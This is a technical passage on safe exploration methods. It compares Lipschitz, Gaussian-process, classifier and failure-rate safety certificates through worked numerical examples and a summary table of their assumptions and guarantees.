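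*Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact calculation to noisy readings. It assumes a limit on the total energy of the noise, which in the simplest case is the sum of its squared values. The method solves an easier problem with one combined limit on the function and the noise, then searches over a single parameter, the assumed noise level, to find the tightest valid bound. The noise doesn't have to be random or independent between trials, but the inputs must all be different, so the method cannot use repeated trials of one setting.

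In the earlier example, a noisy reading of 1.1 certified a distance of 0.5 under the Lipschitz bound but only 0.16 under the Gaussian-process bound. If the noise never exceeds 0.1, the exact bound of Lahr and colleagues certifies 0.536 from the same reading. The 0.16 was therefore low mostly because of how the statistical bound allows for noise, not because of the norm assumption.

#### When the assumed number is too low

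If the engineer assumes a norm of 2 but the true norm is 4, the safety function could be as low as −0.84 at the edge of the region that the multiplier of 2 certifies. This is close to the −1 it could reach at the edge of the Lipschitz region if the constant is really 4. If the true length scale is half the assumed one and the norm is the same, a correct Gaussian process would certify only half of each distance. For a single reading, the assumptions are about equally sensitive to a factor-of-two mistake.

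#### A second reading

The Gaussian process's advantage comes from combining readings. Suppose a second trial, at 0.4, also returns exactly 1. The Lipschitz bound then certifies inputs up to 0.9, which is 0.5 beyond the new trial. The Gaussian process with a multiplier of 2 certifies inputs up to 1.03, and the sharpest bound reaches 1.08. These two limits are further out because a function that gives two equal readings and then falls suddenly must have a large norm, whereas the Lipschitz bound uses only the reading at 0.4.

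If the second trial returns 0.5 instead, the Gaussian process predicts that the decline will continue. It certifies inputs as far as 0.63, slightly less than the Lipschitz bound's 0.65. So which method explores faster depends on the readings as well as the assumptions.

#### Labels and failure limits

The nearest-neighbour classifier permits the whole line because its data contain no failure. The hidden-Gaussian-process classifier of Bachoc, Helbert and Picheny, with its mean fixed at zero, gives a 97.7 per cent probability of safety (the one-sided level of two standard deviations) only within 0.07 of the trial. The Gaussian process conditioned on the value 1 gives that probability up to 0.472 from the trial.

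The failure-rate method of Zhang and colleagues also permits the whole line if its counter starts at zero, which makes its multiplier zero. Starting the counter at 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96 and a permitted distance of 0.48. The method's guarantee holds for both starting values, though the higher one requires a slightly different internal target.

### Which assumptions can safe data refute?

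A safe trial can reveal a wrong assumption before it causes a failure. Suppose the true safety function near the seed is 1 − 2.25x, and the engineer assumes either L = 2 or a norm of at most 2. Both assumptions permit a trial at x = 0.4, which safely returns 0.1. The slope between the seed and this trial has magnitude 2.25, which proves that L = 2 is too low.

The same two readings also refute the norm bound, because the true norm is at least that of the smoothest function through them. If k is the kernel value between two inputs, that function has, for exact readings y and y', the squared norm

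(y² − 2kyy' + y'²)/(1 − k²).

Here k is 0.923 and the norm is 2.36, which is above 2.

The order of trials matters. If the engineer had tried 0.47 first, which both assumptions also permit, the safety value would have been −0.06, and the engineer would have discovered that both assumptions were wrong only by causing a failure.

With this kernel, the stronger assumption is also easier to refute. If the trial at 0.4 returns 0.23, the slope is 1.93, so L = 2 remains possible, but the smoothest function that fits the readings has a norm of 2.06, which exceeds the bound of 2. A check against the ordinary margin would miss this, because the reading is 1.8 standard deviations below the prediction and the margin's multiplier is 2. The sharper multiplier of 1.73 would catch it.

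Noise can hide both errors. If each reading may be off by 0.1, readings of 1 and 0.1 could come from true values of 0.9 and 0.2. The slope is then 1.75, the value given by the correction in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*. The smoothest function that passes within 0.1 of both readings has a norm of 1.87, so neither the slope nor the norm refutes the assumptions any longer.

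#### Why data cannot confirm an upper bound

The data give only a lower bound on L or the norm, but the safety proof requires an upper bound. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) studies a rule that uses the smallest Lipschitz constant consistent with the data, and proves that this estimate converges to the best constant under suitable sampling. After one trial, however, the estimate is 0, which would certify the whole line as safe. The rule is useful for prediction, where an early mistake can be corrected, but not as the only basis for hard safety.

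*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* gives a statistical test for Lipschitz constants when the noise is normally distributed. The test rejects a constant if no function with that constant comes close enough to the average readings. The smallest constant it does not reject is a lower confidence bound on the true one. With enough randomly drawn inputs, the test almost certainly rejects any constant that is too low.

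The paper suggests that a less strict confidence level could make the estimate exceed the true constant more often. But even a very lax level wouldn't guarantee frequent overestimates, because the confidence level only sets their maximum rate. A 95 per cent lower bound exceeds the true value at most 5 per cent of the time, and a 50 per cent lower bound at most half the time.

Practitioners usually add a safety factor instead. In an experiment on a chaotic system, Maddalena and colleagues computed the norm of the smoothest function through noiseless readings, then increased it to 196.1 for their bound. As with Strongin's factor for L, the size of the increase is an assumption.

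#### Errors that matter and errors that do not

Some of the roughness that Tokmak and colleagues expect in unsafe regions does not invalidate the Lipschitz certificate. If the function is continuous, L only needs to bound its slope within the safe region.

This is because, if the function falls below the threshold on a straight line from a safe trial to an untried input, there is a first point where it reaches the threshold, and every earlier point on the line is safe. The slope up to that point is at most L, so the point is at least one certified radius from the safe trial, and a cliff beyond it can't affect the certificate.

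The engineer therefore only needs to know how quickly safety can fall while the machine is still safe, not how the machine behaves after it fails. But this includes the part of the safe region next to the boundary, where the algorithm has no readings at first. If safety drops steeply there, the machine can fail before any pair of safe readings reveals the slope. The argument also fails if the function jumps at the boundary, because it then falls below the threshold without passing through it gradually.

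#### Labels and failure counts

Safe labels can never contradict a classifier that predicts "safe", so only a failure can show that it was wrong.

Failure counts, by contrast, can give an upper limit on the probability of failure. If each of n independent trials fails with the same unknown probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper limit on p of about 3/n when no failures are observed. Thirty trials without a failure give a limit of about 10 per cent, and a limit of 1 per cent requires 299 such trials. One failure among n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

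A few failures can also be strong evidence against a low claimed failure rate. If the true rate were 1 per cent, two or more failures in ten independent trials would happen only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

The formula does not apply within a single search, because the trials are not independent. Thirty safe flights near the seed don't establish that the risk of the next flight is at most 10 per cent. An engineer can apply the formula to complete runs on separately chosen machines, counting each run as one trial.

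### The assumptions side by side

In the table, a violation means that the condition in the second column is false. "Sometimes" in the last column means that safe readings can reveal the violation, but only if the algorithm collects them before it tries an unsafe input.

| Approach | What the user must know | Feedback needed | Guarantee | Effect of a violation | Would it show before a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
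| Lipschitz bound | Upper limits on the slope and the noise | A safety value from each trial | No failures, with certainty | Certified distances are too long | Sometimes, if the slope between two safe readings exceeds L |
| Gaussian process with a norm bound | The kernel, its length scale, an upper limit B on the norm, and the noise level | A safety value from each trial | No failures in the whole run, with probability at least 1 − δ | Error margins are too narrow | Sometimes, if the smoothest function that fits has a norm above B |
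| Gaussian process with a fixed multiplier | The kernel and noise level, and that the function behaves like a random draw from the process | A safety value from each trial | A limited risk per trial, and so a limited expected number of failures | The real risk per trial can be much higher | Sometimes, if too many safe readings fall outside the margins |
| Classifier | That its predictions hold for the inputs the search will choose | Labels, including some failures | None for the whole run unless the predicted probabilities are accurate there | It can permit large unsafe regions | No, if it receives only labels |
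| Limit on the failure rate | A seed that stays safe, and a limit on how often noise is large | A report of each failure | At most a fraction α of trials fail, with certainty if feedback is exact | Failures can continue even after a return to the seed | Sometimes, if readings at the seed begin to fall |
| Several models that must all approve | That at least one model is right throughout the run | Whatever each model requires | The guarantee of the model that is right | All the models permit the same unsafe input | Sometimes, if safe readings contradict every model |
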